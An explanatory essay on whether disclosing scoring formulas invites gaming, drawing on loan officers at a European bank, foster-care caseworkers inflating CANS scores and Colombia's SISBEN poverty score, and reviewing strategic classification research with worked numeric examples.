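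### How the attempts followed the cut-off

Between May 2008 and June 2010, officers made 442,255 attempts at 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 per application. A second attempt is not suspicious in itself, since even customers with the best possible rating averaged about 1.5 attempts, presumably because officers had mistyped something or the customer had changed their mind about the loan.

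A change of policy makes the data more telling. In January 2009 the bank's managers, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets as they were. The average number of attempts depended on the customer's first rating as follows:

| First rating | Attempts in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Attempts from January 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
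| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Customers whose first rating was 12 passed under the old rule but failed under the new one, and officers began making many more attempts for them. Customers first rated 15 failed under both rules, but the new rule left them four notches short instead of one, so officers gave up sooner. The number of attempts hardly changed for customers first rated 1 to 10. If the recession had made officers more careful or customers' finances more complicated, the number should have changed for those customers too.

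Officers also changed the entries that were easiest to change. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score improved between the first and last attempts, while the other four scores barely changed. An officer types in a customer's debts but cannot change SCHUFA's score or the transactions on an old account. By the last attempt, about 16 percent of the applications that failed at first were good enough to pass.

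### Correcting mistakes or making them?

An honest officer might also check the form for errors after a rejection and try again. If officers had only been correcting errors, loans that took several attempts should have turned out about as well as others with the same final rating.

Loans that only just passed defaulted more often when they had more than two attempts. In 2008, among loans with a just-passing rating of 14, 12.15 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those with one or two. After the change, the figures at the new cut-off of 11 were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. Two notches above the cut-off, where officers had no need to improve the rating, the difference was about half a percentage point in 2008 and disappeared after the change.

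Other details suggest manipulation. The first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not, so the new entries seem to have added little real information. Default was more common when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they reduced a customer's costs or liabilities. Officers had to file proof of income, such as a salary certificate, but they could hide a debt by leaving it out.

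None of this shows that any particular officer lied, and customers who needed several attempts may have been riskier in ways the rating didn't capture. But it would be odd if these customers had moved from one rating to another in the same month that the cut-off moved.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, describes manipulation as widespread among the bank's loan officers. Those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year, presumably because they were running out of time to meet their targets. The paper estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (yearly profit as a share of owners' capital) by 1.5 percentage points, which would be €15 million a year for a bank with €1 billion of capital.

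### What the officers knew about the formula

Officers saw the rating after every attempt and knew whether it had passed, so they did not need to know the model's weights. Berg and colleagues do not say that the bank ever disclosed the weights to them.

The invented loan score shows why. Say an officer knows only that the bank has refused an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and owes €8,000. She doesn't know that each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points, or that the cut-off is 50. She enters debts of €7,000 (46 points, refused), then €6,000 (48 points, refused), then €5,000 (50 points, approved). After three attempts, she knows a debt figure that will get this applicant approved. The bank couldn't have hidden from her that debts matter, because its form asks for them.

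The bank's experience is therefore evidence that staff may change data when an organisation pays them for one outcome and lets them enter the data that decide it. It is a poor argument for withholding a formula from staff who can test it as often as they like.

### Raising a foster child's needs to raise the pay

Loan officers gained personally from changing the data. Foster care caseworkers did something similar with no bonus at stake, and many thought they were protecting the child.

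*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes eight months at a child-welfare agency that served about 900 families and 1,300 children in a midwestern American city. One of the researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 members of staff. State rules required the agency to use an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). CANS has 104 items in eight areas, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a follow-up study in the same child-welfare system.

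Caseworkers complete CANS within 30 days after a child enters care or moves to a new home, and again every six months. It was originally meant to help everyone involved agree on what the child needed and plan services such as therapy. The state later used the same scores to set foster parents' pay, reasoning that a child with greater needs takes more time and money to look after. The scores also determine which of five levels of foster home is recommended. The higher levels are for foster parents trained to care for children with serious difficulties.

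The system sets foster parents' pay using the scores a caseworker enters for the child. If the foster parents think the rate is too low, the caseworker can raise the scores until it goes up. Eighteen of the 20 people interviewed recognised that caseworkers did this. One supervisor said that staff came under pressure to score children higher, and that "children are being exploited for payment".

Under the pay rule, foster parents who took a child to therapy and helped her calm down could expect her needs score to fall at the next assessment, and their income with it. Another supervisor said they were "punished because the kid's needs go down". Basic pay was low and good foster homes were scarce. Several foster parents had given notice because they couldn't afford to continue, and moving to yet another home can do a child lasting harm. If a caseworker truthfully reported an improvement, the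 child might lose her home.

Caseworkers were also short of time. A proper assessment involves talking to teachers and others who know the child, and one consultant said it could take hours. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said that because of high caseloads, caseworkers could speak only to the foster parents, whose pay depended on the answers. Half said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience to deal with these conflicts by gaming the scores.

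### Was there really no other way?

Saxena and colleagues write that many caseworkers saw gaming as the only practical way to use their own judgement. CANS left out much of what they considered important. For example, it covers only the past 30 days of a child's behaviour. One consultant described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays and needed care day and night, so one foster parent had to give up a job. For the rest of the year, the assessment showed that the child was doing fine.

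One supervisor explained that caseworkers could legitimately cover costs such as transport and school activities by requesting an "exceptional rate", without changing the scores. But this took longer than raising a few scores and needed a supervisor's approval, and few caseworkers would think of it with the assessment due the next day.

It is hard to say whether this was gaming, if gaming means seeking an undeserved result. The family of the child who fell ill each winter probably deserved more money, and a caseworker who raised the child's scores would have been falsifying the record to get them a fair payment. Eight of the 20 interviewees did not consider such decisions unethical or unsound, because they thought the system was designed to work that way. But other foster parents exaggerated a child's problems just to be paid more, and it is impossible to tell the two kinds of case apart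 from the scores.

### What became of the care plans

The false scores affected children's care as well as pay, because the same scores determined which services a child received. Of the 20 interviewees, 12 recognised that inflated scores led to unnecessary services. One case manager described children who went to therapy because of exaggerated scores. When the therapist asked such a child why he was so sad, he would reply, "I'm not sad." Unnecessary services wasted money, and the study warns that children in care may also suffer from repeatedly hearing that something is wrong with them.

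The agency also used CANS to follow children's mental health over time, and changes in the scores influenced where they lived. Suppose a child's true score falls from 30 to 20 in a good foster home, but the caseworker enters 30 again to protect the family's income. The record then shows no improvement in that home. If a new caseworker later enters the true score of 20, the child seems to have recovered suddenly, though the improvement happened months earlier. Such handovers must be common, because Saxena and Guha report that most case managers leave within two years. Someone who inherits the file can't tell which scores reflect the child's needs and which were inflated to keep the foster parents.

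Even without manipulation, the scores would have been hard to interpret. A therapist told the researchers that children's behaviour can get worse early in treatment because they are working through difficult experiences, so a higher score may be a sign of progress.

The study does not show how many scores caseworkers changed or by how much, because nobody compared the scores with independent assessments of the same children. Many of the people quoted were supervisors and consultants describing what caseworkers did. But they were talking about their own agency, and the practice was so familiar that 17 of the 20 spoke of CANS as a way of setting rates.

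### An assessment without a total

The same agency had developed its own assessment, called 7ei, for "seven essential ingredients". A team discusses the child and family, scores them in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the carers' ability to cope, and plans what to do next. The agency's leaders resisted combining the scores into one number, although improvement in these areas is associated with more stable placements. They believed that staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment when something depends on a single figure.

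Seventeen of the 20 interviewees liked that 7ei let them discuss ideas, though 11 complained that it added to their workload. Saxena and colleagues describe no manipulation of 7ei like that of CANS. The lack of a total score may have helped, since there was no cut-off for a caseworker to push a family over. But 7ei also had no effect on anyone's pay, and colleagues who knew the case agreed on the scores together. The two assessments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

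The findings show that hiding the questions was unnecessary in this agency. Staff knew the seven areas of 7ei well and used them at every meeting the researchers observed. By contrast, 17 of the 20 did not think of CANS as an algorithm until the interviewer pointed out its automated parts. But they knew that higher needs meant higher pay, and that was enough to game it.

### Colombia's poverty score

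In Colombia, the formula for families' poverty scores was released to local officials, who could misuse it. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover report that scores suddenly began to bunch at the limit for social benefits at the same time. An earlier version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2010), gives the evidence in detail.

From 1994 to 2003, Colombia's municipalities interviewed poorer households for a register called SISBEN, or the Census of the Poor. Its urban part contains about 18 million people. A formula turned answers about housing, utilities, education, and family make-up and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other programmes such as housing improvements. The central government supplied the questionnaire and scoring software,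 but each municipality decided when to interview households and processed the answers itself.

At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, especially in 1997, which suggests that local politicians were using them to win votes. This was not necessarily corrupt, because the families could still receive accurate scores.

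Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp break appeared in the scores, with far more families just inside the limit of 47 than just outside it. The break grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no break at 47 in the scores from before 1998 that they could distinguish from chance. The rush of interviews before elections also faded. By then people were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, so a politician could gain more by lowering scores.

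### How officials lowered the scores

Camacho and Conover recalculated every score from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the scores in the register and showed the same break at 47. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore usually changed the answers the software used to calculate them, rather than overwriting the scores themselves.

A few municipalities were less careful. Four recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all low enough to qualify. Another group of 14,354 families, mostly from eight municipalities, had zeros for every part of the score, which is extremely unlikely.

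The most striking evidence came from families with nearly identical answers. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people who lived in different neighbourhoods but all had a score of 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled all the interviews. It looks as though someone had found a set of answers that worked and used it repeatedly, since neighbours copying each other could hardly have produced the same answers across different neighbourhoods.

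About 415,000 people across the country had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, whereas a 1993 national survey suggests that only about half the population would have. And 91 percent of them were interviewed after 1997.

These direct traces cover just over 2 percent of the urban register. Camacho and Conover estimate that far more people, about three million, had their scores changed. They compared the register with what they would expect from household surveys, and they call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If it is right, the number of people with altered scores equalled about a third of the number who should have received benefits, and the cost was roughly 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

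### Could something else explain the break at 47?

Colombia's 1999 recession would have moved people down the whole scale, since poorer families have lower scores, but there is no reason why it should pile them up on one side of 47. Camacho and Conover applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, and found no break in any of them.

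The researchers counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump in their number just below 47, so the formula itself does not explain the break there. They also checked whether municipalities had become better at finding the poor, or whether poorer municipalities had done their interviews later. Neither seemed to be the case, and neither would easily explain a break at exactly 47.

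Local politics does help to explain the break. It tended to be larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. Close elections made no difference in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The break also tended to be slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers to monitor officials, though this relationship was weak.

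Some of the families who benefited may have been poor but misjudged by the formula. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that lowering their scores could then have done good. But if officials chose families for their votes, the money went to people with connections rather than to those who needed it most. It's also hard to believe that officials were helping poor families case by case when 45,000 people had identical answers.

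### Comparing the three cases

| | European bank | CANS in foster care | Colombia's poverty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff knew | The inputs and the rating after each attempt | The questions, and that higher needs meant higher pay | The whole formula, from some time after July 1997 |
| Repeated attempts | As many as the officer wanted | Caseworkers could raise the scores if the rate was too low | Officials could reuse answers that had worked |
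| Who entered the data | The loan officer | The caseworker, often relying on the foster parents | The municipality |
| What they gained | A bonus and a better place in the rankings | A foster home that stayed open, and less conflict | Votes |
| Permitted way round the result | None | An "exceptional rate" that few requested | None described |

In all three places, the people who wanted a certain result also controlled the data that produced it. The bank's records show especially well that this control mattered. The pay scheme and the officers' knowledge of the formula were the same for all five parts of the rating, but only the part made up of figures that officers could easily alter improved after a rejection. Officers also made slightly fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account history.

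The reward varied, and the person who changed the data did not always gain money. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) provides experimental evidence that the reward matters. In a controlled experiment, a bank began to pay some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. Defaults rose by 24 percent, although the approved customers looked no worse on paper, and the researchers' model of default lost its predictive power. The researchers attribute this to officers overlooking warning signs that were not in the data, rather than to false entries. Evidently, a badly chosen reward can make a score unreliable even if all the data behind it are true.

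Repeated attempts made it easier for staff to find a false answer that produced the result they wanted, so they had less need to know the weights. The same could be true for Allegheny County's call screeners. Trial and error is slower when a score depends on many answers, as it did in Colombia. A loan officer may need to change only one debt, but an official who wants to move thousands of families below a score of 47 can save a lot of work if a pamphlet lists what each answer is worth.

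The lack of an override is a weaker explanation. The bank's officers changed the data because they had no other way to get a rejected loan approved, but with the same bonus, they might have used an override just as freely. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that in small business lending, internal control led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings for their clients. People who can't make a decision themselves may try to influence it through the information they pass on. The exceptional rate in foster care suggests that offering a formal exception does little to prevent falsification if changing the data takes less effort.

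### Did disclosure cause the gaming?

The bank's records cannot show whether disclosure encourages gaming, because disclosure did not change during the study. They show that gaming followed the cut-off, and that it can be common even when staff have apparently never seen the weights. The foster-care study also has no period or group with less disclosure for comparison. Its interviewees blamed the gaming on the assessment's rigidity and its link to pay.

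Colombia is the only case where we can compare scores from before and after officials received the formula. The break appeared soon after they received it, at exactly the score where the formula would be most useful to them, and Camacho and Conover ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations. Municipalities had controlled the data and politicians had wanted votes from the beginning, so neither can explain the timing. This is good evidence that disclosure made large-scale gaming easier.

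This evidence is not conclusive. There is no comparison group, because the agency did not release the formula to only some municipalities. The exact date of the release is also uncertain. Around the same time, the public was learning that families needed a score of 47 or less, which would have made low scores more valuable to voters even if the formula had stayed secret. And since the break was larger where elections were close, knowing the formula seems to have mattered most to officials with a strong reason to use it.

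Researchers could run a better test by giving the formula to a random half of the offices that use a tool, keeping staff pay and control over the data the same in every office, and comparing how often scores land just on the favourable side of the cut-off in each group. They would also have to check later outcomes, such as loan defaults, to distinguish false entries from honest corrections.

For a second census, which began in 2003, the Colombian government wrote a new formula and kept it secret. It also introduced a new questionnaire and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities, so any improvement could have come from those changes rather than the secrecy. Individuals still manipulated the second census, according to a 2008 study by Bottia and co-authors that Camacho and Conover cite.

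## What makes a disclosed model open to gaming?

Colombia's officials seem to have needed the formula to lower scores on a large scale, whereas the European bank's loan officers manipulated scores without it. Explanations of such differences usually start from a simple game that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues described in *Strategic Classification* (2015). An organisation first publishes its rule for accepting or refusing people. Each person then decides whether to change the data that the organisation will see.

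Hardt and colleagues describe a school that wants to admit promising children and knows that children from homes with many books do better. If parents find out that books count, they can fill an attic with unread ones, and the number of books soon stops predicting how well a child will do.

### When is a false entry worth making?

Let x be the true data about a case and x′ the data after a change. The rule f either accepts or refuses the data it receives. Changing x to x′ costs c(x, x′), which may consist of money, effort or the risk of trouble. Passing is worth b to the person who could make the change. She makes it if f refuses x, f accepts x′, and

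c(x, x′) < b

If several changes would work, she picks the one with the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and refusal as −1, so b is always 2 in their paper, but only its size relative to the cost matters.

The invented bank's score is 40 + 10 × monthly income − 2 × liabilities, with amounts in thousands of euros, and the cut-off is 50. The applicant who earns €2,000 a month and owes €8,000 scores 44, so she needs six more points. Suppose her loan officer, who enters the data, gains a benefit of 3 from an approval. Leaving out debts reduces the officer's net benefit by 0.5 per thousand euros. Inflating income reduces it by 6 per thousand, because doing so requires forging a salary certificate.

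The officer can gain six points by hiding €3,000 of debt. This costs 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is less than 3, so she does it. She could also gain them by adding €600 a month to income, but that costs 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is more than 3. Income is therefore harder to game than liabilities, even though it has five times the weight.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add the risk of being caught. When costs rise in proportion to the change, the price of passing through one input is

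points missing × cost per unit ÷ weight + chance of detection × loss if caught

Without checks, this gives 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for liabilities, as before. If the bank catches one in five false debt figures, and being caught leaves the officer 10 worse off than getting away with it, the result rises to 1.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5. She then doesn't change the debt figure, even though the formula is still just as public.

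The amount of debt the officer must hide also depends on the weight the model gives it. If each thousand euros of debt lowered the score by four points instead of two, the officer could gain the six points by hiding half as much. A designer who gives an input a large weight because it predicts well also makes it more rewarding to falsify.

This simple game fits some of what happened in the real cases. In the game, nobody makes a bigger change than she needs, so altered cases should pile up just past the cut-off, as Colombia's did at 47. Nobody alters a case that is too far from the cut-off, because the effort outweighs the benefit. That would explain why the European bank's officers tried harder for customers one notch short than for those four notches short.

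An officer who knows the weights and the cut-off can also work out in advance which false entry is easiest to make and how large it has to be to change the result.

### Raising the cut-off

The bank could publish the formula and raise the cut-off by 12 points, to 62, to offset the gaming. The officer will accept a cost of at most 3 per applicant, which is enough to hide €6,000 of debt and add 12 points. With the higher cut-off, no applicant whose true score is below 50 could pass by having their liabilities altered. An applicant at 49 would need 13 points, at a cost of 3.25, which is over the officer's limit.

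But the bank now refuses an honest applicant who scores 55 and deserved to pass. She would get her loan if the officer hid €3,500 of her debts, at a cost of 1.75. The new cut-off therefore gives the right results only if officers falsify the records of everyone who scores between 50 and 62. Even a willing officer can't help another applicant who scores 55, earns €1,500 a month and owes nothing, because she has no debts to hide and inflating her income would cost 4.2.

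Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule of this general kind can be nearly the best possible when the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value for the starting point and a value for the end point, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more. The organisation should then accept people whose data would be expensive enough to fake, and raise its threshold by the most anyone would pay to pass. If every family would buy up to 100 books to get a child admitted, a school that wanted children from homes with at least 200 books should ask for about 300.

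The best rule in this sense is the one that makes the fewest mistakes. This measure leaves out what deserving people spend to satisfy the rule, which researchers call the "social burden". Families who already had 200 books are no better off for buying another hundred, and the school learns nothing new about their children.

For other kinds of cost, even finding a good rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. These are worst-case results, and a bank with two inputs would not have this problem. It would struggle instead to learn b and c for its own officers, because nobody keeps records of the cost of lying.

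### Finding out a hidden rule

The bank might prefer to keep the old cut-off and hide the formula. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because the rule may leak or outsiders may work it out from past decisions.

The European bank's officers got loans approved by trial and error. An officer who can see the score can work out the whole formula the same way. She enters zero for both income and debt and gets 40. Changing only income to 1 gives 50, so each thousand euros of income adds 10 points. Changing only debt to 1 gives 38, so each thousand euros of debt subtracts 2. If the cut-off is a whole number between 0 and 100, she can find it in at most seven more attempts by halving the range each time.

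Applicants get far fewer tries, but they can pool what they learn. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the credit bureau's secret score.

### Misjudging a hidden rule

People who work out a rule from a few examples often get it slightly wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that these mistakes can harm the organisation as well as the people it scores. The paper considers a firm that adjusts its rule to account for gaming, assuming everyone knows the rule, but then keeps it secret.

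Suppose the invented bank raises its cut-off to 62 without telling anyone, and the officers come to believe it is 60. The table shows what happens to applicants with enough debt to hide.

| True score | Cut-off 50, officer knows it | Cut-off 62, officer knows it | Cut-off 62, officer thinks it is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Officer alters data, bank approves | Bank refuses | Bank refuses |
| 49 | Officer alters data, bank approves | Bank refuses | Officer alters data to reach 60, bank refuses |
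| 55 | Bank approves | Officer alters data, bank approves | Officer alters data to reach 60, bank refuses |
| 61 | Bank approves | Officer alters data, bank approves | Officer changes nothing, bank refuses |
| 65 | Bank approves | Bank approves | Bank approves |

The officer's belief is off by only two points, but the bank now refuses everyone between 50 and 62, all of whom it wanted to accept. If she thought the cut-off was 64 instead, the bank would lose far fewer of these applicants. She would give up only on those between 50 and 52 and raise the others' scores more than necessary.

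Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public. They prove that this difference is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people greater than twice the public rule's error rate.

The only applicants whose outcomes change are those who would pass under the public rule but fail under the secret one. Suppose they make up 12 percent of applicants, and the public rule gets 5 percent of all applicants wrong. Then at most 5 percent of applicants are undeserving people whom the public rule would have passed. The other 7 percent or more deserved to pass, so secrecy adds at least seven errors per hundred applicants and removes at most five.

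Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much secrecy might raise the error rate, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, with six inputs such as available credit and length of credit history. They simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a limited number of past decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

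Secrecy also hurt people with few contacts to learn from. In one case that Ghalme and colleagues simulated with the site's real social network, an applicant would have got a loan on her true data. But the site had turned down nearly everyone she knew, so she changed her data and was refused as a result.

These results are weaker evidence against secrecy than they may seem. The applicants' behaviour was simulated, and decisions were judged against the site's own risk score, not against whether people repaid. The applicants also had only one try, while an officer who saw a refusal at 60 would hide a little more debt and try again. Most importantly, Ghalme and colleagues compared secret and public versions of a rule designed for people who know it. If a bank left its cut-off at 50 and its officers did not know how to reach it, the bank would not lose the applicants at 55. Ghalme and colleagues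 also found examples in which secrecy reduced errors.

A firm could design a good rule if it knew how people would misjudge the rule. But a bank that hides its formula can no longer predict what its officers will do.

### When the rule keeps changing

Organisations often revise a model as they see results. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who deals with one person after another and can change the rule each time. They assume that if the current rule is secret, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students might look at earlier years' admission scores. The most recent past rule has a relative weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

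In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9. This happens because people with long memories keep responding to rules that the decision-maker has dropped. Suppose the bank discovers that it should reward savings and stop counting debts. For a while, good applicants keep using their savings to pay off debts, and the bank rejects them for having no savings.

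Mistakes also arise when people have to guess the rule, because they may change their data and still be refused. If many different kinds of applicant could have ended up with the same altered record, the organisation can't tell which kind it wrongly refused. In some cases the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of true records that people could disguise as the same one. By contrast, people who know the rule and can't meet it have no reason to change their data, so the organisation sees their true data and can learn from it.

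Shao and colleagues make the decision-maker's task much easier by assuming that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that the decision-maker eventually learns whether each person deserved to pass. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would correct its mistakes more slowly under either policy.

### Announcing several possible rules

An organisation could also disclose part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) model an organisation that announces several possible rules and uses one of them. They assume that people are so cautious that they change their data only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list.

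Hiding only the cut-off has a limited effect. If the bank says the cut-off is between 50 and 62, a cautious officer either aims for 62 or gives up, just as she would if the published cut-off were 62. Hiding which inputs matter can do more, because people who are strong on every input can more easily satisfy several formulas at once. On artificial data that suited the method, a rule that ignored gaming was right 62.9 percent of the time, while a published rule that allowed for gaming was right 88.4 percent of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent.

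In an experiment on another artificial dataset, Hikri and Rosenfeld increased uncertainty by allowing more possible rules. The burden on deserving people first fell and then rose.

An officer who can try again without penalty has no reason to be so cautious. The conclusions about secrecy depend heavily on what people do when they don't know the rule, and researchers disagree about this. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people learn from examples, Shao and colleagues that they average past rules, and Hikri and Rosenfeld that they prepare for the worst. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that no model of partial knowledge has become standard. A bank would have to find out how its own staff and customers behave before it could apply any of these results.

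### Gaming or improvement?

Podimata points out that some people respond to a rule by becoming better candidates, although much of the early research treated every change in response to a rule as cheating, as this discussion has so far. A student who studies harder to get into a university, for example, is doing what the university wants.

Some researchers distinguish causal inputs from proxies. Changing a causal input changes the outcome the organisation cares about, such as whether a borrower repays, while a proxy is only correlated with that outcome and can change without affecting it. Years with one employer would be a proxy if long-serving staff repay more often only because they earn more. An applicant who turned down a better-paid job to protect her record of service would then get a higher score but be less likely to repay than if she had taken the job.

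Applicants can change many inputs either honestly or by deception. The applicant at 44, for example, could pay off €3,000 of her debt from her wages or hide it. But an honest change doesn't necessarily make her a safer borrower. If she pays off the €3,000 from her savings, which the score ignores, she owes less but has less to fall back on if her car breaks down. The weight of −2 came from comparing different borrowers in past records, so it doesn't measure how one borrower's risk changes when she reduces her debt.

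Whether people cheat or improve depends partly on which requires them to give up less. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe an applicant who can give up 0.6 to earn a qualification or 0.2 to lie about her assets. Being caught would leave her 2 worse off than getting away with the lie. If the lender detects 5 percent of such lies, her expected loss from lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she lies. If the lender uses the same formula but detects 40 percent, the same applicant's expected loss from lying is 1.0, so she earns the qualification.

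### When can publishing the rule help the organisation?

An organisation may gain from publishing its model, even when some inputs are easy to fake, if publication leads people to improve. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse an employer who chooses between applicants using one causal input and one that is merely correlated. They find that the employer does better by publishing the algorithm under a broad set of conditions.

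Suppose, for example, that strong applicants for a job often belong to a chess club, though chess doesn't improve their work. Suppose also that a training course would make anyone better at the job. The job is worth 4 to each applicant. The course costs a strong applicant 2 and a weak one 5, because the weak applicant would need to repeat it. Joining the club costs almost nothing.

While the rule is secret, club membership helps the employer pick out strong applicants, and nobody takes the course. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone joins the club, so membership no longer helps. The employer then relies on the course, which only strong applicants take, so it can tell them from weak ones and the people it hires are better trained.

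The strong applicants who would have got the job through chess now have to pay 2 for the course, so they may be worse off. Transparency can therefore hurt applicants even when it helps the employer. The example also depends on the costs. If the course cost a weak applicant only 3, both kinds would take it and the employer could no longer tell them apart. If it cost a strong applicant more than 4, nobody would take it.

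An employer may have other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy or competition, which the study did not consider, according to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations are likely to overstate the danger of gaming when secrecy protects their private interests.

### Lenders and borrowers who adapt to each other

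Wang and colleagues consider a single employer, but lenders also respond over time to what applicants do. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates many lenders and many applicants. Lenders can set a moderate or a strict cut-off. Good applicants, who would repay anyway, can apply as they are or pay to look even better. Bad applicants can fake their data at a cost of 1 or actually improve at a cost of 5. Both groups gradually adopt whatever has been working best.

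When half the applicants were good and moderate lenders could not detect faking, the simulation always ended with all lenders strict, all good applicants paying extra to get in, and all bad applicants faking and failing. The invented bank's cut-off of 62 places a similar burden on good applicants. Lenders could stay moderate in the long run only if there were enough good applicants to offset the losses from fakers. Because an unpaid loan cost five times what a repaid one earned, more than five in every six applicants had to be good.

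Couto and colleagues then let moderate lenders detect all faking. From 96 percent of the starting points, lenders became moderate, good applicants no longer had to pay extra, and bad applicants improved. No real lender detects all faking, so the researchers also tested a version in which strict lenders told refused applicants how to qualify and accepted those who really improved. In most runs, all bad applicants improved, but good applicants still paid extra. In other runs, faking and strictness rose and fell in cycles.

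The bad applicants' behaviour in the first simulation follows from how Couto and colleagues set it up. Strict lenders refused them whether they faked or improved, and moderate lenders accepted them in both cases, so improving could never get them a better result than faking. The more useful finding is that people began to improve once lenders rewarded improvement and could tell it apart from faking.

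Updating the model more often did not protect lenders. In one set of simulations, lenders who adapted five times as fast ended up accepting fakers from 52 percent of the starting points, up from 30 percent. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study found that faster updates reduced the risk for both sides, so it is still unclear whether they help.

### When an employee enters the data

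These studies are mostly about people who change their own data, once, at their own expense. A loan officer who enters data for hundreds of customers differs from those people in several ways.

A loan officer who learns the rule once can use it repeatedly. An applicant would have to ask friends about their loans to work out the rule, but an officer sees decisions every day and may be able to test entries on a real case. Secrecy is therefore likely to be less effective against officers than against applicants, and officers will also misjudge the rule less often.

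The officer's costs also differ from the applicant's. An applicant who wants to look less indebted may have to find someone to take over the debt, and a larger debt is harder to move. For the officer, typing 5 takes no more effort than typing 7. Suppose a false debt figure of any size costs her 1.5. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and owes €20,000 has a score of 30, but would have 70 with no debts on the form. When hiding debt cost 0.5 per thousand euros, raising his score to 62 would have cost 8. Now it costs 1.5, so the higher cut-off doesn't stop her, and the applicants with the most debt have the most to gain. In practice, a debt of zero might look suspicious, so her costs probably rise somewhat with the size of the lie. Even so, the European bank's officer reduced a customer's recorded debts by €13,000 in a single step.

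The officer usually can't make real improvements instead, because she doesn't control the customer's income or debts. She can correct a mistake or advise him to pay something off before he applies, but that may take too long when she has a sales target to meet this week. So the benefit that Wang and colleagues describe doesn't apply to her. It might apply to a teacher, who can raise a pupil's maths grade by teaching better as well as by marking generously, as Chicago's experience with its "on track" indicator suggests.

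The bank also has more control over the officer than over its applicants, because it decides what an approval is worth to her. If it changed her bonus so that an approval was worth 1 instead of 3, and she again lost 0.5 for each thousand of debt she hid, she would raise no applicant's score by more than four points. The bank would not have to raise the cut-off or hide the formula, so honest applicants would lose nothing.

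A loan officer who falsifies figures is also easier to catch than an applicant, because she does it on many loans. Suppose the bank checks 2 percent of loans at random and finds every false figure in the ones it checks. An applicant who lies once has a 2 percent chance of being caught. An officer who falsifies 100 loans has an 87 percent chance of being caught at least once, and could lose her job.

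If the bank doesn't catch her, the damage can spread to the next version of the model. The bank's records will contain many customers who seem to owe little but default anyway, so a model trained on them will give debts a smaller weight. Officers will then have to hide more debt to gain six points, but the bank will also be worse at recognising applicants who honestly report that they owe too much.

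## Does the risk of gaming justify keeping a model secret from the public?

Staff who enter the data can often game a model without seeing its formula, as the European bank's loan officers did. Most members of the public get fewer tries and don't see a new score after each one, so secrecy is more likely to work against them. The argument for secrecy is strongest when an organisation is looking for people who deliberately break the rules.

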